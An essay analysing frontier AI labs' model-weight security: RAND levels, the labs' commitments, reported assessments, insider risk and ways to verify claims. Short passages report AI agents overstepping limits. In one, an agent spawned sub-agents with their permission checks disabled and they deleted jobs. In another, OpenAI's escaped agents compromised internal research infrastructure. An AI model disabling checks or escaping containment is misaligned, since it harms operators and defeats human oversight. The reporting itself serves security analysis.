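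Two of the newer labs have had lapses like those at startups. In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz alerted the company. An xAI employee left a key to private models in public code. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2025 that the key still worked about two months after an outside firm warned the employee.

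Google DeepMind could be expected to do best because it can draw on the security staff of its parent company, which has defended itself against foreign spies since at least 2009, when hackers in China stole some of its intellectual property. Little is public about intrusions at DeepMind, but in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account over about a year. An employee with access can get past many of the defences that stop outsiders, and an experienced company may take as long as an inexperienced one to notice.

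## What the record says about labs' claims to protect model weights

Frontier labs say they guard their model weights far more closely than the sales records, chat messages and source code that outsiders have accessed so far. If so, the known breaches may reveal little about how safe the weights are. But outsiders need some way to check the labs' claims, and a lab could do everything it promised and still leave its weights vulnerable to the thieves who want them most.

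### The RAND security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, provides the usual scale for rating how well labs protect their weights. It sorts attackers into levels by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. A lab reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers listed there.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
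| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

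At SL3, a lab keeps the weights in a few central places, limits how many people can reach them, and has everyone else use the model through interfaces that don't expose the weights. It also monitors for insider threats and pays outside experts to try to steal the weights. SL4 calls for stricter versions of these measures because the lab has to assume that attackers know of unpublished flaws, can recruit an employee, and can tamper with equipment before it arrives.

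For SL5, RAND's researchers recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how much data can leave, and hardware that runs the model without ever releasing the weights. Much of that hardware did not exist at the time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum summary, estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a huge investment.

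The levels cover physical theft and bribery as well as hacking. Since an attacker can choose the easiest route, a lab's level depends on its weakest defense. A lab whose network could keep out a foreign intelligence service is still not at SL4 if a thief can bribe a technician for $50,000.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic bases its promise on ASL-3, the standard it put into effect on May 22, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the standard should protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

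The definition of "sophisticated insider" covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. It depends on access rather than skill, so it includes a junior engineer who can request an hour's access but excludes a skilled hacker in the sales department who can't.

Anthropic widened this exclusion eight days before the standard took effect. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It therefore covered an employee who stole the weights for money, with no foreign government involved. The amendment of May 14, 2025, which Anthropic called minor, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

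The timing makes it look as though Anthropic weakened the standard so that it could claim to meet it. A kinder explanation is that, while preparing to declare the standard met, the company found it couldn't honestly promise to protect the weights from its own engineers, so it narrowed the promise. Either way, Anthropic promised less in May 2025 than it had led readers to expect the previous October.

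In the February report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, staff log in with physical security keys, and only laptops that Anthropic manages can connect to the systems that hold the weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a thief would need more than a stolen token to perform them.

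Another control limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about four and a half hours, but at a hundredth of that speed it would take more than 18 days. The limit gives the security team a much better chance of noticing a theft, though it doesn't prevent one.

The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models could substantially help a moderately resourced team make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic itself plans to keep up its ASL-3 protections, log all critical development work, and fund "moonshot" research on stopping the best-resourced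 attackers. The company says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because less careful developers would then set the pace.

This reasoning applies more strongly to pausing development than to preventing theft. A lab that secures its own weights removes one source of danger whatever its rivals do. But if two labs have equally capable models, a thief will target the one with weaker security, and the careful lab will have spent a lot of money for little public benefit. Shared rules would solve that problem, and Anthropic says it wants them.

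Anthropic's second risk report, published on August 14, 2026, states the limits of its security more bluntly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that examines the document from a security specialist's point of view, relays its statement that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker). The post also relays reasons to expect that protecting weights will get harder: labs keep adding data centres from providers with uneven security, better models help attackers too, and thieves have more reason to take the weights as labs close off easier methods such as distillation.

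### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version requires stronger security for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability. It lists types of control, such as restricted staff access and independent security audits, rather than a RAND level, so readers can't easily tell which thieves OpenAI expects to stop. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt its development until the company had worked out adequate protections.

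OpenAI added more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test their own containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also says it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

OpenAI adopted these measures to keep models from getting out, but some should hinder thieves too. A thief inside the training systems needs a way to send the weights elsewhere, and cutting off their internet access removes the most obvious one. The copies that serve customers are harder to isolate because they have to receive questions and send back answers.

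Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its security recommendations. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets and do not show what level Google has reached. Google DeepMind also said that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers did something similar.

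### The assessments reported in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told a newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

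Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an assessor without inside access can miss both good controls that a company never publicised and gaps that it never admitted. But the objection does little to address the main concern, because Anthropic itself says it can't stop the most capable state attackers.

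The disagreement is therefore about whether the labs fully reach SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, considers frontier companies broadly equivalent to that level. One possible reason for a lower rating is that RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop some insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover threats from the employees with the best access. The published accounts do not show whether the reviewers reasoned this way.

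The Washington Times (2024) reported that researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had spoken to insiders at several leading labs and concluded that some of the labs had very poor defences against espionage. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 controls later, so the labs have probably improved since then, but attackers have improved too.

### Whether ordinary breaches say anything about the weights

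Labs can argue that a break-in at a sales or HR system doesn't show that their model weights are exposed, because the weights have separate protections. No outside intruder is publicly known to have reached the weights at OpenAI or Anthropic, although Hacktron and Cathedral both got into other systems. A company may also sensibly accept more risk in its sales software than in the systems that hold its most valuable asset.

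An incident in April 2026 supports this argument. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they could query Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the unauthorized access. It could do so because they never had the weights. Someone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model indefinitely.

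The opposing argument is that a lab's office systems and the systems that store its model weights are too closely connected. The same engineers read email and request access to weights, often on the same laptops. The labs' IT departments manage those laptops, and an intruder who controlled the system that decides which laptops to trust might be able to approve their own laptop. Salary records and private messages could also help a foreign intelligence service find an employee who is in debt or angry with the company.

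The strength of a set of barriers depends on whether one failure can defeat several of them. To use invented figures, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one employee's account, and access to the weights requires two employees. If the two takeovers are independent, the attacker has a 0.25% chance of getting both accounts. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the attacker takes over the login system and can act as anyone. Even though the lab still requires two people, the total chance rises to about 2.2%, roughly nine times as high.

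Shared habits are harder to measure. In one case in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was logging that employee's AI use, so Anthropic learned about the agents only from the damage. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its automated monitoring still does not cover everyone who works on sensitive clusters.

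There is no evidence that these agents accessed any weights. The case still weakens the separation argument, because an ordinary lapse, an outdated setting that nobody had reviewed, occurred on systems that Anthropic regarded as very sensitive. A thief who quietly copied files would have left a less obvious trace than these agents, which deleted many jobs.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its escaped agents compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. This is stronger evidence about weight security than Hacktron's intrusion, because research systems are much closer to the weights than a help forum is.

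On balance, a breach of business software should only slightly lower confidence in how well a lab protects its model weights. The exact amount depends on the details of the breach, and companies rarely publish the most useful ones.

### What to ask about the next incident

The most important detail is whether any account the intruder controlled could request access to the weights, approve someone else's request or change the rules for approval. If none could, the incident provides little evidence about the security of the weights. Control of an account that could approve requests would be a serious problem even if the intruder never approved one.

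The risk to the weights also depends on what the breached system does for the rest of the company. A tool that manages employees' logins, installs software on their laptops or delivers updates to servers may give an attacker a direct route to the weights, while one that stores sales contacts has little connection with them. Investigators can check whether the protected environment also contains the same supplier's software or a copy of the same secret.

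An outsider would also want to know whether the intruder tried to reach the weights. If the logs show twenty blocked attempts, the barrier worked at least against that attacker. But if the intruder took some sales data and left without trying, "no weights were accessed" is true but doesn't show whether the barrier works.

Finally, what a breach shows about a lab's security depends on the intruder's skill. Two or three researchers working for several days have roughly the resources that RAND assigns to attackers at its lowest security levels, although AI tools now let small teams do much more than in 2024. If such a team gets near the weights, the lab can hardly claim SL3. A breach in which a foreign intelligence service got no further than the company's email would be evidence that the weights are well protected.

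### Why no known theft is weak reassurance

No theft of a leading lab's flagship weights is publicly known, but less closely guarded weights have leaked, and people found out quickly. In 2023, after Meta shared its LLaMA weights with approved researchers, someone posted them online. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

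Those leaks became public because somebody published the files. A criminal gang would probably reveal a theft too, since it would need to threaten the lab or find a buyer. But a state that stole weights would gain most by keeping the theft secret. It could run the model on its own computers, study how it works and perhaps return to steal the next version. The lab would learn of the theft only if it detected the copying.

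The lack of a reported theft is stronger evidence that none occurred when a theft would probably have become public. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that criminals have stolen a lab's weights, and thinks the public would have heard about four in five such thefts by now. Hearing nothing lowers the estimate to about 5%. If the observer starts with the same 20% for theft by a state, but thinks only one in ten such thefts would have become public, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

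The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that gangs have not taken the weights, but very weak evidence that states have not. It does not suggest that a state has taken them. Even the lab's own managers may not know, though they are better placed than anyone else to find out. A lab would give the public much better evidence if it said how far back its access logs go and whether outsiders had searched them for signs of copying.

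### Insiders

The most awkward gap in the labs' promises is theft by employees who already have access to the weights. In an online dispute over whether Anthropic met its own standard, critics asked how many people the standard's exclusion for insiders covers. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, and some of those companies' staff may be able to access the machines that process the weights. One critic argued that hundreds of people, including many outside Anthropic, had the opportunity and a motive to steal the weights, and that few readers of the policy would expect it to treat such people as insiders.

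An Anthropic employee denied that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. The critic answered that authorisation was irrelevant. Anthropic's definition refers to access to systems that process weights, so it could include a technician who has no permission to access the weights themselves.

The critic's reading of the wording is better, but access to a machine does not necessarily give someone usable weights, because the weights may be encrypted and a cloud provider has its own guards and logs. Anthropic still has a problem whether or not cloud technicians count as sophisticated insiders. If they do, Anthropic's standard does not commit it to stopping them. If they don't, the company is claiming it can stop them and should be able to show how. Publishing a rough count of the people the standard excludes would settle much of the argument.

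A criminal case in October 2026 brought the risk from insiders into the news. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

Until a court decides, the case isn't proof of a theft or even an attempt. The allegation also concerns conversations, which can reveal plans and passwords but can't transfer a model weights file of several terabytes. Still, the case shows why RAND's levels include physical security, since limits on network traffic wouldn't stop a recorder under a table. In 2024 Anthropic planned regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance equipment as part of its ASL-3 preparations.

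The labs appear to be taking espionage more seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. People who have run or hunted spies will know how a foreign service might approach a researcher, but they can't do much if hundreds of employees need frequent access to the weights.

### Whether outsiders can check the claims

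Much of what the public knows about weight security comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic publishes the most useful account, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose. A company that admits it can't stop states from stealing its weights is more believable when it says it can stop criminal gangs, though it can only disclose the weaknesses it has found.

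*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that the company redacted caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls, but it doesn't identify the six. The company has good reason to withhold these details, since a list of exceptions would help thieves, but as a result readers can't tell whether the two-person rule covers every copy of the weights or only most of them.

Outside review could avoid this problem, but Anthropic's own policy requires little of it. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but under the policy this check does not cover results. A full outside review of a risk report is required only if the report both covers models capable of dramatically speeding up research and has significant redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, has been able to request one in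 other cases.

Outsiders have found problems when given access. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise tested whether someone could steal the weights, but both show that a reviewer can see confidential material and still disagree with the company in public.

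A lab could run a similar test for weights by placing a file of random numbers, the same size as a real model, behind the same controls as its weights and paying an outside team to steal it. The team would start with a stolen employee account and a budget that matches one of RAND's levels. The lab could then publish whether the team succeeded and how long staff took to notice, while keeping the team's method secret. Anthropic had a similar idea in 2024, when it planned to plant fake weights as traps for intruders.

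If a hired team tried to steal a lab's weights and failed, that would not prove the weights are safe. Another team might succeed, and no hired team can kidnap an employee's relative or bribe a chip supplier. Government agencies could simulate more of what a foreign intelligence service might do. Rosen wants the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that frontier developers answer to an agency with power to act on their test results, and OpenAI has asked governments to require developers to secure their systems. Until such rules exist, the labs decide who reviews their security and what the reviewers may see.

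### Whether the promised protection is enough

If Anthropic and OpenAI really are at SL3, they can stop most of the thieves who have attacked AI companies so far. The gangs that robbed Railway's and Northflank's customers wanted keys they could use within hours, and few of them could run a stolen frontier model, which takes many expensive chips. SL3 might be a sensible target for a company worried mainly about crime.

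States are the harder case because some have the chips, the patience and a strong reason to want the weights. The labs' defenders can point out that openly downloadable models are only months behind the frontier. The blogger who examined the August report considers one of them, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to invited users because of its hacking ability. If that is right, a thief gains little. A stolen model also loses its advantage as better ones appear, so delaying a theft by a year may be almost as good as preventing it.

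This argument applies better to commercial losses than to dangerous abilities. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become harmless when a newer one comes out. The labs also have unreleased models, and a state would presumably steal the best one it could find. It would get that model without the developer's safeguards, perhaps when a few months' lead matters most.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend roughly SL4 security once models could automate AI research. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. SL4 protections take more than a few weeks to add, so a lab that waits until it is sure its models can automate research will probably add them too late.

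Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Mehta notes that this could slow the development of new models. A researcher who now tries an idea in an afternoon might have to wait for approval and work in a sealed room. No lab will want to accept these restrictions while its rivals do not, which is the best argument for Neuberger's view that governments should require them.

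A state would now want AI companies' unpublished discoveries as well as their weights. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that such discoveries threatened widely used encryption, as Faisal reports. A description of one might fill a few pages. A limit that makes two terabytes of weights take 18 days to copy would let a one-megabyte document out in under a second. Researchers probably also discuss their findings in email and chat systems that outsiders have already reached. For secrets of this kind, labs can't dismiss a breach of ordinary business software by pointing to the separate controls around the weights.
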